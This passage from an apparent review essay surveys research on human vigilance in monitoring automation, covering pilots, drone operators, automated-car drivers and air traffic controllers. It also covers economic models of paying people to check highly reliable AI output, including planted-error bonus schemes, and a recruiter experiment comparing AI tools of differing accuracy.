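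In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. Only about half of the participants who also had other tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it came late. Participants who only had to monitor the same display did better. Each participant produced a single hit or miss, so the experiment cannot distinguish poor sensitivity from a strict response threshold. It does show that complacency can occur without repeated failures that people have learned to ignore.

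A developer who supervises several coding agents always has other tasks competing for attention, while a radiologist who reads drafts one at a time resembles the participants in Parasuraman's second experiment, at least until a phone call interrupts the reading.

### Airline pilots

In *Thoughts in flight* (2014), Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and Jonathan Schooler, who studies mind wandering, tested 18 airline pilots, whose job involves monitoring. The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator into New York's Kennedy airport. They could let the flight computer manage the descent or set each altitude and speed themselves. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the immediate task, the flight more broadly, or something unrelated.

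At the higher level of automation, 56% of pilots' answers concerned the broader flight, compared with 29% at the lower level. Thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%. Automation seems to have given pilots time to think ahead, as its designers had hoped. Unrelated thoughts made up 21% of answers at the lower level and 18% at the higher. Gouraud and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that pilots' minds wandered more with more automation, but these percentages do not support that.

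Unrelated thoughts depended more on whether the flight was going well. They made up 21% of pilots' answers when the flight was on course to meet the required altitude and speed, and 7% when it was about to miss those targets. They made up 25% of answers when neither pilot was operating the automation, and 2% when one was. The comparison between levels of automation is weaker evidence, because pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one.

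In a second experiment, reported in *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) gave 16 working 747 pilots the role of "pilot monitoring", which airlines created so that one pilot keeps watch while the other flies. The monitoring pilot had to call out as the aircraft climbed or descended to each assigned altitude. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours and knew that experimenters were observing them, yet they missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made all nine callouts.

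Performance did not decline over the flights, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average. In laboratory studies, much of the usual decline happens within that time, but the pilots rarely watched for more than a few minutes without interruption because they had to answer the radio, talk to the other pilot and operate equipment. These duties may have prevented a decline by breaking up the watch, but they also caused misses. Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they were only monitoring and 42% when they were busy with something else.

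When the pilots were not busy, their minds wandered in 43% of the checks. This was as common at the start of a flight as later on. Casner and Schooler suggest this is because experienced pilots, unlike novices in a laboratory, already know how seldom the task needs them. When they could, the pilots also saved unrelated thoughts for the gaps between callouts. Near the airport, where they had to wait for the controller's next instruction, 32 of their 38 unrelated thoughts fell in these gaps. Earlier in the descent there were few gaps, and pilots who reported an unrelated thought shortly after a callout was due had made 68% of those callouts, compared with 91% for pilots whose thoughts were on the flight.

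Responsibility also seems to have mattered. When the autopilot did most of the flying, both pilots had an automatic system to watch and similar amounts of free time, but the monitoring pilot was thinking about something else in 41% of checks, compared with 21% for the pilot officially flying. This is consistent with Hancock's view that the design of a monitoring job affects how well people can do it.

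Casner and Schooler conclude that monitoring may offer "few paths to success", since diligence, interruptions and mental breaks can all lead to misses. Their results support this for interruptions and, less firmly, for mental breaks, but not for diligence, because they never observed pilots monitoring diligently for a long period. They also could not explain 12 of the 35 misses. A callout is a scheduled duty rather than a rare fault, so missing one is more like forgetting an appointment than overlooking a tumour. A pilot might also omit the callout and still notice if the aircraft flew through its altitude.

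### Drone operators on long missions

Military drone missions can last many hours with little happening, and operators commonly report boredom and fatigue. Mary Cummings and colleagues recreated these conditions in *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013). Thirty people each supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, and the software needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time.

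Distracted operators did not always perform badly. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the second best scored only 1% lower and was distracted for almost a third of it. He looked back at the screen at regular intervals, just often enough to respond when the automation needed input. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. An employer who saw only that an operator was reading a magazine could not have told whether he was doing the job well. But the software prompted operators for input at intervals, so checking the screen periodically might not catch a fault that raises no alarm and disappears before the next glance.

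A busier two-hour simulation gave each of 131 psychology students four drones and about two tasks a minute. In the harder of the two main tasks, software marked tanks in a photograph as enemy targets, and the student had to confirm or reject each recommendation. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in shape. The software was right 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. In the group with the worse software, accuracy on the tank task held fairly steady for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. Accuracy declined less in the group with the better software. On an easier task, counting green diamonds, accuracy held up better over the second hour.

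The students' performance began to decline late and recovered near the end, both of which are unusual. In laboratory monitoring tasks, performance normally declines most in the first half hour. The recovery suggests that the students were still able to do the task but had lost motivation. They rated the workload as low, at 32 to 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, and felt much less engaged afterwards, but no more distressed.

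Students also agreed with the software less as the session went on, especially when it was unreliable. On the tank task they accepted too many recommendations at first and too few by the end, whereas growing complacency would have had the opposite effect. One possible explanation is that tired students saw the software's advice as one more thing to evaluate and began to ignore it, even though the better software would have helped them. A tired supervisor may therefore reject good output as well as accept bad output.

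Detection can also depend on what operators are allowed to do after they spot something. Gunn and colleagues (2005) found that people became worse at detecting threat warnings over a simulated drone mission of about 32 minutes. When Parsons and colleagues (2007) let participants destroy the threats they detected, the decline disappeared.

### Two accounts of missed hazards in automated cars

In a partly automated car, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and takes over if the software fails. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a similar job. Researchers agree that such drivers react worse as time goes on, but some blame too much mental work and others too little.

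Eric Greenlee and colleagues argue that people miss things while monitoring because the task overloads them, not because it bores them. For *Driver vigilance in automated vehicles* (2018), they had 22 people ride in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards the car might not handle. There were 15 hazards, one every two to three minutes. Participants detected far fewer as the drive went on and responded more slowly to those they detected. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. In a 2019 follow-up, Greenlee's group made the monitoring more demanding and found that drivers missed more hazards, which fits overload better than boredom.

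In *Underload on the Road*, a review of 20 papers, McWilliams and Ward (2021) argue that automated driving gives drivers too little to do. They reason that driving on a clear motorway is already monotonous, and that automation removes most of the driver's remaining tasks. After automated drives, people often reported a lower workload than after manual ones, and less engagement than before they set off. In one experiment with 184 people and 35-minute drives, engagement fell for everyone, but it fell further among those who had used automation. McWilliams and Ward excluded studies in which drivers did something else at the same time, so their argument concerns drivers who are trying to use the system as instructed. The samples ranged from 10 to 184 people and the drives from 2 to 60 minutes, and all but two of the papers used simulators.

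Saxby and colleagues (2013) compared the strain of difficult driving with the strain of sitting in an automated car. In their second experiment, 168 students used a driving simulator for 10 or 30 minutes. Some drove against gusts of wind, and others sat in a fully automated car. Every participant then faced an emergency while driving by hand. Those who had driven in the wind felt overloaded and distressed but reacted as quickly as usual. Those who had sat in the automated car felt disengaged and were slower to brake and steer.

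The difference between the tasks is large enough to explain much of the disagreement. Greenlee's participants had to keep searching for hazards that appeared every few minutes and unsurprisingly found the work demanding, whereas Saxby's passengers had nothing to find until the emergency. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, suggest that the two theories may describe different kinds of fatigue, passive fatigue from low arousal and active fatigue from sustained mental load. A driver could experience both on different stretches of road.

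McWilliams and Ward also concede to the other side that even undemanding monitoring uses up attention. The remaining dispute is largely about whether easier monitoring would help or hurt, and the driving experiments are consistent with both answers. Greenlee's 2018 experiment had no group of manual drivers, so it does not show how much of the decline was due to automation. In Saxby's experiment, drivers from the automated car had only just taken the wheel again, so some of their slowness could have come from the change of role rather than from wandering attention.

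Cars on real roads are currently closer to Saxby's quiet condition. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one partly automated vehicle that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles an hour, the driver would intervene about once every two and a half to four hours.

### From simulators to workplaces

In most of these experiments, events that needed the participant's attention were far more frequent than they would be for a real supervisor. The table shows how often they occurred.

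| Experiment | Length of watch | Something to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, better routine | Four sessions of 30 minutes | Every 5 minutes |
| Molloy and Parasuraman | 30 minutes | Once |
| Casner and Schooler, monitoring pilots | Three flights of about 16 minutes | Every 5 to 6 minutes |
| Four-drone simulation, better software | 2 hours | Every 7 to 8 minutes |
| Greenlee and colleagues, 2018 | 40 minutes | Every 2 to 3 minutes |
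| Saxby and colleagues, second experiment | 10 or 30 minutes | Once |

At the other extreme, Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, so the experiments probably understate how often a real supervisor would miss one. AI systems vary widely in how often they fail. The experiments cover rates like that of a coding agent that makes a mistake every few minutes, but not the much lower rate of a medical tool that makes one serious error in several thousand cases.

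Many participants were also students or other volunteers who had no training in the job and faced no consequences for missing a failure. Professionals know what a fault looks like and have reasons to care, so they might do better. But the pilots show that experience does not eliminate lapses. It may even encourage some, since a person who has seen many uneventful flights has learned that it is usually safe to let their attention wander.

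Real operators also move about, talk and take on other duties. In 1987, Robert Mackie argued that workers outside the laboratory seldom get to stare at a display for long. Casner and Schooler cite studies of lifeguards and prison guards, who often had to stop scanning to deal with people breaking the rules. The classic steady decline in vigilance may therefore be uncommon at work. Workers may also miss more signals during interruptions than laboratory results would lead us to expect, because the standard vigilance task has no interruptions.

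Air traffic controllers are among the most closely studied professionals whose main task is to watch for long periods. Gouraud and colleagues describe experiments in which controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft and recalled less about the traffic as it grew heavier. Controllers cannot act on recorded traffic, so these results apply more to a future job of supervising automated traffic control than to the present one.

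*Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviews 34 studies of how to measure or predict controllers' vigilance. Twenty-two studies used professional controllers, and the rest used students or trainees. Most had between 10 and 30 participants, and most took place in simulators. The most common methods were recording the brain's electrical activity (20 studies) and tracking the eyes (17 studies).

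In 26 of the studies, physiological signals changed measurably with vigilance or with time spent on the task. Slow brain waves, for example, grew stronger as vigilance fell. Eye and heart measures gave less consistent results, and most studies that used them did not report whether they rose or fell. Computer models built on these signals classified a controller's state correctly 64% to 100% of the time. But researchers usually trained and tested a model on the same few people, and in one study accuracy dropped markedly when researchers tested the model on controllers who were not in its training data. The studies differed too much for Aich and colleagues to pool the results.

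The review therefore gives good evidence that professionals' alertness varies during a session, but much less evidence about how many conflicts they miss as a result. Detecting a controller's tiredness with 95% accuracy does not establish that the controller would overlook an aircraft. Aich and colleagues also warn that current monitoring systems cannot reliably tell an underloaded controller from an overloaded one.

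Only four of the studies used data from real shifts or something close to them. One of these followed 57 people and linked controllers' alertness to safety occurrences and traffic volumes, but predicting lapses was not part of the study. No study tested a predictive model in live operations. Performance in live work could be better or worse than in a simulator. A controller whose career depends on avoiding errors may try harder than a volunteer, but fatigue builds up over several days and nights of shifts, while most simulator studies last a single session.

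Researchers would struggle to count misses even in a working control room. Aich and colleagues point out that a lapse of attention leaves no trace in the system's logs or the radio recordings. Investigators can establish how close two aircraft came, but not what the controller was paying attention to in the seconds before.

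## Economic models of paying people to check reliable AI

When a checker approves an AI's output without reading it, there is usually no trace, as when an air traffic controller's attention lapses. An employer therefore cannot pay for attention directly and has to pay for results. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal wants the agent to work carefully but observes only how the work turned out. Economic models of AI checking mostly examine whether paying attention is worth the checker's while, and set aside whether people can sustain it.

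### The human-AI contracting paradox

*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 paper by Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, describes the central problem. If a firm pays a checker for correct output and the AI is nearly always right, checking hardly changes the checker's pay, because the output will almost certainly be correct anyway. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the more reliable the AI is, the more a firm must pay to keep someone checking it. In Dell'Acqua's earlier model, which Collins outlines in *Human-AI collaboration*, people relax for much the same reason.

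A simple case shows how fast the pay rises. The AI errs with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of catching an error if there is one. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each further bit of care costs more than the last. The firm pays R for a correct output and nothing for a wrong one. An output is correct if the AI was right, which has probability 1 − p, or if the AI was wrong and the worker caught it, which has probability pe. The worker's average gain per output is therefore

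R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

A small increase in effort raises expected pay at the rate pR and the worker's cost at the rate e. The worker stops where the two are equal:

e = pR

To keep effort at 0.5, the firm must set R at 0.5/p. The units of money are arbitrary.

| AI's error rate, p | Pay per correct output, R | Average pay per output | Cost of the worker's effort | Average pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
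| 0.1 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.125 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49.75 | 0.125 | 9,950 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 499.75 | 0.125 | 999,500 |

The worker checks equally carefully in all three rows. When errors become ten times rarer, the firm pays ten times as much per output and about a hundred times as much per error caught.

According to the Wharton summary, Bastani and Cachon predict that firms may limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. All three responses can occur in the simple case. Suppose each undetected error costs the firm 1,000. The firm can go without a checker, or it can pay for full effort (e = 1), which requires R = 1/p and catches every error. At the error rates below, any intermediate level of effort costs more than the cheaper of these two options.

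| AI's error rate | Cost per output with a checker | Cost per output without one | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 | Checker |
| 5% | 20 | 50 | Checker |
| 3% | 33 | 30 | No checker |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | No checker |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | No checker |

A firm whose AI errs 10% of the time would turn down a free upgrade to one that errs 3% of the time, because its costs would triple from 10 to 30. It would upgrade only to an AI that errs less than 1% of the time, and would then dismiss the checker. Full effort costs the worker only 0.5 per output, so even at an error rate of 0.1%, a checker would prevent twice as much loss as the effort costs. The firm would still dismiss the checker because it would have to pay far more than 0.5 to get that effort.

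Bastani and Cachon also conclude that firms do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of its outputs, all within a recognisable tenth of them, so the error rate there is 10%. The firm can offer 5 per correct output in that tenth and nothing for checking the rest. The worker still catches half of all errors, and the average cost across all outputs is 0.475 instead of 49.75. By this reasoning, radiology software that errs only on one kind of scan would be far cheaper to supervise than equally accurate software whose errors could occur on any scan.

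### Hidden effort and the floor under pay

The paradox depends on two conditions. One is that the firm cannot observe effort. If it could, it would offer 0.125 per output on condition that the worker exerts an effort of 0.5, and the AI's error rate would make no difference. Software can record how long a radiologist keeps a scan open, but an open scan is weak evidence that the radiologist is examining it.

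The other condition is that pay cannot fall below zero, which economists call limited liability. If the firm could fine its workers, then at an error rate of 1% it could pay a worker 0.375 for each correct output and charge 49.625 for each wrong one. The difference is still 50, so the worker still chooses an effort of 0.5, but now earns an average of 0.125 per output, exactly the cost of the effort. The incentive comes from the gap between the rewards for right and wrong outputs. When the firm cannot impose fines, it has to create that gap by paying more for correct outputs, which are nearly all of them.

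Few employees would accept a fine of 132 times their ordinary pay. Even conscientious employees would incur it, because a worker with an effort of 0.5 misses half of all errors. Legal liability for harm can act like a fine. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making an AI's operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system.

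### Two impossibility theorems

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) set out to prove that no pay scheme can avoid this problem if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct. Their model replaces the simple case's formulas with general ones. A worker who exerts effort e catches an error with probability q(e), bears a cost c(e), and gets utility μ(w) from an amount of money w. The utility function allows for risk-averse workers, who prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average.

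The first theorem covers linear pay, such as a fixed sum per correct output, and workers who are indifferent to risk. To keep effort above some minimum, average pay per task must satisfy

E[W] ≥ C/p

where C is a positive number that depends on the minimum effort. The second covers any scheme in which a further correct output never reduces pay, and it allows for risk aversion:

E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C log(1/p))

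Here μ⁻¹ converts utility back into money. The schemes covered include spot checks on a random sample, bonuses for high average accuracy, and rewards for agreeing with other workers. Both lower bounds grow without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, but at very different speeds. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold, while log(1/p) only triples.

The second theorem has limited scope because its proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate and holds the number of tasks fixed. A firm that knows its AI's error rate can set a rule to match and judge the work in larger batches. In the simple case with p = 0.001, it could pay 824 if all the outputs in a batch of 1,000 are correct and nothing otherwise. The worker again chooses an effort of 0.5, about 61% of batches pass, and average pay is roughly 0.50 per output instead of 500. But the batches must grow as errors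 become rarer, and the firm must establish whether every output in them is correct, which would leave it little need for the worker if it could do so cheaply.

The theorems also don't cover pay that depends on what the AI originally produced. A firm that keeps the AI's drafts could pay a bounty for each error the worker corrects. In the simple case, a bounty of 0.5/p again produces an effort of 0.5. It costs an average of only 0.25 per output at any error rate, because the firm no longer pays for outputs the AI got right. But when errors are rare, the bounty is very large and the worker seldom earns it. At p = 0.001, it is 500, and the worker earns it about once in 2,000 outputs. Risk-averse workers value such a bounty at less than its average payout. For a worker whose utility is the square root of the money, the average cost at this error rate rises to 125 per output, and it again grows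 in proportion to 1/p.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose to make errors common enough to reward. The firm deliberately gives the worker some outputs that it knows to be wrong, which they call sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. Suppose the firm plants an error in a share ρ of outputs and pays a bonus b. Ignoring any pay tied to ordinary outputs, the worker's gain from effort e is

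ρbe − e²/2

which is greatest when e = ρb. With a planting rate of 5% and a bonus of 10, effort is again 0.5. The worker catches half of the planted errors, so the average bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per output. The AI's own error rate appears nowhere in the calculation. The general condition in Yin and colleagues' theorem is ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e), where the primes stand for the effect of a little more effort.

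This would also change the firm's choices in the earlier example. It could get full effort by paying an average bonus of 1 per output at any error rate, so it would have no reason to refuse a better AI, and it would keep the checker until the error rate fell to about 0.1%.

The scheme works only if the worker cannot tell planted errors from ordinary outputs without checking them. The firm can create as many planted errors as it wants by altering the AI's answers, but these may not look like the AI's own mistakes. Or it can reuse real AI mistakes that people have corrected. Yin and colleagues consider these much harder to recognise as plants because the AI actually made them, but the firm needs a stock of them, which may go out of date when a new version of the AI makes different mistakes.

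If planted outputs are imperfectly disguised, the incentive is weaker but doesn't disappear. The worker's effort on an ordinary output depends on how likely they think it is that the output was planted. If they put that chance at 4% instead of 5%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can recognize every planted output immediately, effort on ordinary outputs falls to zero, while performance on the planted ones still looks excellent.

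Planted errors can also be too easy without being obvious. Yin and colleagues argue that this matters little in work like proofreading, where most of the effort goes into finding errors and fixing them is simple, as long as finding the planted error takes the same careful reading. That condition may be hard to meet. For example, a radiologist who learns that planted errors always concern the lungs has good reason to check the lungs in every draft and skip the bones.

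Another weakness is that the model has no false alarms, because it assumes that workers accept the AI's answer unless they have found an error. When only two answers are possible, as in one of Yin and colleagues' simulations, a worker could reverse every answer without looking and get every planted error right. This would earn an average of 0.5 per output for no effort, compared with 0.125 after effort costs for an honest worker. The firm would soon notice, but to prevent this it would have to penalise false alarms on outputs it knows to be sound.

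The firm also has to pay to make or find each planted error, and someone has to know the right answer. If that costs 20 per planted error, a 5% planting rate adds 1 per output, four times the average bonus. Since effort depends on ρ multiplied by b, the firm could instead plant errors in 1% of outputs and pay a bonus of 50. This would keep the average bonus at 0.25 and cut the cost of planting to 0.2 per output. But a rarer prize again appeals less to risk-averse workers. For the worker with square-root utility, the average bonus would be 2.5 at a planting rate of 5% and 12.5 at 1%. Planted errors also take up some of the worker's time, and the firm has to remove any that the worker misses. This is simple for a queue of draft reports, but planting errors in a moving car would be dangerous.

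Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on labelling data for statistical estimates, using simulated workers who followed the model's assumptions. Reaching a given precision cost about 80% less than with the alternatives on data from a US election survey, and about 70% less on protein data. The scheme still did better than the alternatives in one variation where the workers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the firm expected. Real savings could be similar if people respond roughly as the theory predicts.

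### Extra pay for unpleasant work

The planted-error scheme leaves the worker better off by 0.125 per output if effort is the job's only drawback, but boredom could be another. Economists since Adam Smith have expected unpleasant jobs to pay more than pleasant ones that need the same skill, because otherwise people would not take them. They call the difference in pay a compensating differential.

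Whether such pay improves the checking depends on how boredom affects the worker. If an hour of checking is equally dull however carefully the worker looks, boredom is a fixed cost. The firm has to raise base pay to fill the job, but effort stays the same. If boredom makes it harder to be careful, for example by doubling the cost of effort from e²/2 to e², the same planted errors and bonus produce an effort of 0.25 instead of 0.5. A higher base wage would then attract applicants without improving the checking.

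The contracting paradox does not necessarily leave checkers badly off. A worker who earned 499.75 for effort that cost 0.125 would be very well paid for dull work. Economists call pay above the minimum a worker would accept a "rent", and a firm that wants careful work under limited liability often has to pay one. The risk for workers is that the firm decides careful work is no longer worth the rent.

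Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model this decision. Their worker can choose high effort, which always produces good output, or low effort, which produces it with probability q. The firm sees only the output and cannot pay less than zero. To get high effort, it must pay a wage of at least

(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) ÷ (1 − q)

for good output. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but helps less with the extra care that especially reliable work requires. The cost of low effort then falls by more than the cost of high effort, the gap widens, and the wage needed for high effort rises. In an invented example, good output is worth 12, low effort succeeds 60% of the time, and the worker could earn nothing elsewhere.

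| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of low effort | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of high effort | 4 | 4 |
| Wage needed for high effort | 5 | 7.5 |
| Firm's profit from high effort | 7 | 4.5 |
| Firm's profit from low effort | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Job the firm offers | High effort | Low effort |
| Worker's gain from the job | 1 | 0 |

The firm replaces what Fahn and colleagues call a good job, which gives the worker discretion and responsibility for quality, with a bad job that is narrow, standardised and low-paid. The worker loses the rent and the firm's profit falls from 7 to 6.2, so the AI has made both worse off. The good job would still create more total value, 8 compared with 6.2. Workers may still adopt the AI because it makes their current job easier. In a wider version of the model, lower profits also lead firms to advertise fewer jobs, which worsens workers' alternatives and makes bad jobs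 more attractive to firms.

Fahn and colleagues expect firms to stop paying for verification, among other things, so their model suggests that many careful checking jobs might disappear rather than become miserable. This result depends on AI helping more with low effort than with high effort. Tools that made careful checking easier, such as automatic tests for a developer's code, would narrow that difference and reduce the wage needed for high effort. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a better outcome for workers. In its model, better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the rent the firm must pay. Firms in Fahn and colleagues' model face similar pressure but can avoid it by accepting low effort.

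Workers also value parts of a job for their own sake. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in four countries and found that a fifth of workers would stay in their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary. They were describing their current jobs, few of which are likely to consist mainly of checking AI.

The economist Joshua Gans models how AI affects enjoyable work in *But I Like Doing This!* (2026). Workers accept lower wages for tasks they enjoy, which gives the firm a reason to leave those tasks to people. But the firm may also automate a task because people enjoy it and would spend longer on it than the firm wants. Dolan (2026), in *Why salaried jobs might handle AI differently than hourly ones*, notes that the model fits research and software development better than tightly scheduled shifts, and that Gans rejects any general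 rule that firms automate the least enjoyable tasks first. A developer who likes writing code and dislikes reviewing it could therefore end up with only the reviewing. The firm would save on coding but have to pay more for the remaining job. Bainbridge described plant operators who switched the process to manual when managers were away, perhaps to keep a task they enjoyed.

In Gans's other model, *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), workers find meaning both in producing something useful and in the difference their own performance makes. A machine that could do the task reduces the second kind of meaning even if nobody ever uses it. For example, a worker might want a wage of 8 for a meaningless job but accept 6 because the result depends on them. At that wage, the firm would not buy a machine that costs 7. But if the machine's existence reduces the value of that meaning from 2 to 0.5, the worker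 wants 7.5, and the firm buys the machine, paying 7 for what used to cost 6. If an existing contract fixes the wage, the worker bears the loss instead, until leaving would be better. The machine's developer can profit from the lost meaning only where wages respond to it, because it can then set its price against a worker who costs 7.5 instead of 6.

Someone who checks AI is an odd case for this theory, because the AI already does the task and the worker only corrects it. When the AI is very reliable, almost none of its outputs depend on the checker. But most of the job's value may come from a few corrections, and a radiologist who catches one tumour the AI missed might think a year of checking worthwhile.

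Checkers' corrections may also help train the AI that replaces them. In Gans and Landry's *Training Your Replacement* (2026), workers can cooperate with such training or obstruct it while remaining productive, for instance by leaving exceptions unlabelled. Because the job ends once training is complete, the threat of dismissal deters shirking less, and the firm has to pay a higher rent. The firm can remove the incentive to prolong training by credibly promising a completion bonus equal to the rent the worker would have earned without AI.

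### Attention as a choice

In the models of Bastani and Cachon and of Yin and colleagues, workers choose whether to pay attention. Mackworth's telephone message, which revived his volunteers' detection after an hour, fits this view. The view fits less well with the airline pilots who missed a quarter of their callouts while experimenters watched. In the simple case, the thousandth output takes no more effort to check than the first, so there is no vigilance decrement. If attention lapses even in people who are trying, extra pay will buy less checking than e = pR implies.

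The simple case also assumes that a given effort catches the same share of errors however rare they are. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. If higher pay doesn't fully remove this effect, the pay needed to hold detection steady rises even faster than 1/p. Planted errors might then have a benefit that the model omits. With an AI that errs once in 1,000 outputs, a 5% planting rate raises the share of faulty outputs from 0.1% to about 5%, which could make checkers better at noticing errors as well as more motivated to look for them.

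In the simple case, people check only for money, but professionals have other reasons too. Suppose a radiologist minds missing an error as much as losing a sum m. Effort becomes p(R + m), where p is the chance of an error and R is the bonus for finding one. With no bonus, a radiologist with m = 500 would still choose an effort of 0.5 at p = 0.001. Like the bonus, this motive weakens as errors become rarer, which partly supports the Wharton summary's warning that professional norms alone will not sustain attention. Pride in reading every scan properly is different because it does not depend on finding anything.

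Workers in the models also know how often the AI errs. In practice they have to estimate it, and under accuracy-based pay, someone who thinks the AI errs half as often as it does will put in half the effort. Experience may not correct the mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because of biases in what they verify.

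Skill is missing too. A worker in these models can always catch errors by trying harder, whereas Bainbridge warned that long monitoring erodes the ability to do so. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model by Singh and colleagues in which people learn only from cases where the AI fails and lose skill when they leave cases to the machine. To keep their skill constant, they must work on at least this share of cases themselves:

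γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, the share is 91% at a failure rate of 10% and 99% at a failure rate of 1%. A firm that solved the pay problem could still find itself with well-motivated checkers who no longer recognise a fault, unless it also gave them most of the work to do by hand.

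## Experiments with people checking AI output

The contracting paradox implies that people check an AI less as it becomes more reliable. Dell'Acqua tested a similar prediction on professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). Other researchers have since given wrong suggestions to radiologists and faulty code to programmers, and found that people often miss errors even after looking for them.

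### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. The AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to score higher. The recruiter can accept the AI's verdict, or can make an effort that costs C and always leads to the right decision. If a share p of all candidates are good, the probability that this one is good is

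P(good) = p s^(a−1) ÷ [p s^(a−1) + (1 − p)(1 − s)^(a−1)]

Here a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, the score carries no information, and as a grows, the score becomes nearly conclusive. If a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, the recruiter makes an effort only when the AI leaves enough doubt to make it worthwhile, which means P(good) lies between C and 1 − C.

A more precise AI makes fewer mistakes but leaves the recruiter in doubt less often, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates. The table shows this for an invented case in which half of the candidates are good. C is 0.1, so the recruiter examines any candidate they are less than 90% certain about after seeing the AI's output.

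| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter examines | Wrong decisions by the two together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 10% | 0.7% |

In this model, wrong decisions rise from 1.0% to 1.6% when the AI improves from 75% to 87.5%. The recruiter is still better off, because the effort saved outweighs the harm from the extra mistakes. Recruiters who wrongly distrust the AI also make better decisions, because the model assumes that effort never leads to a wrong decision. Dell'Acqua accepts that perfect accuracy through effort is unrealistic, but expects the tension between precision and effort to remain without that assumption.

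Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform, at their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. One group had no AI. The other groups each had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

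Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent about 19 seconds, slightly less than recruiters with no AI. They also agreed with their AI more often, about 74% of the time compared with 53%. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of clicks to open parts of an application, hardly differed between the groups.

The effect on accuracy was much weaker. Collins calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AIs could easily be chance (p is about 0.5). The weaker AI's advantage is clearer in a score that also counts how confident recruiters were, but even there p is about 0.05. Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence* reports that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than recruiters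 with none, but in Collins's figures they were right slightly more often.

Collins also points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. The recruiters disagreed with about 26% of its recommendations when only 15% were wrong, so they must have overruled many correct ones. He concludes that a firm should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The model's assumption about effort fails here, because recruiters working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Collins's advice is harder to apply to code, since a programmer can often run a test that shows whether the AI was wrong.

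Collins also questions whether the accuracy figures caused the difference in effort. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some", and recruiters may have reacted to these words instead. He thinks another experiment is more likely to reproduce the difference in time than the difference in accuracy.

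Dell'Acqua attributes most of the weaker AI's benefit to the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience. Compared with having no AI, the weaker AI raised their accuracy by about 3 points and the better AI by 1. The perfect AI raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by 11 points and the others' by 17, apparently because experienced recruiters overruled it more often. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small compared with their margins of error.

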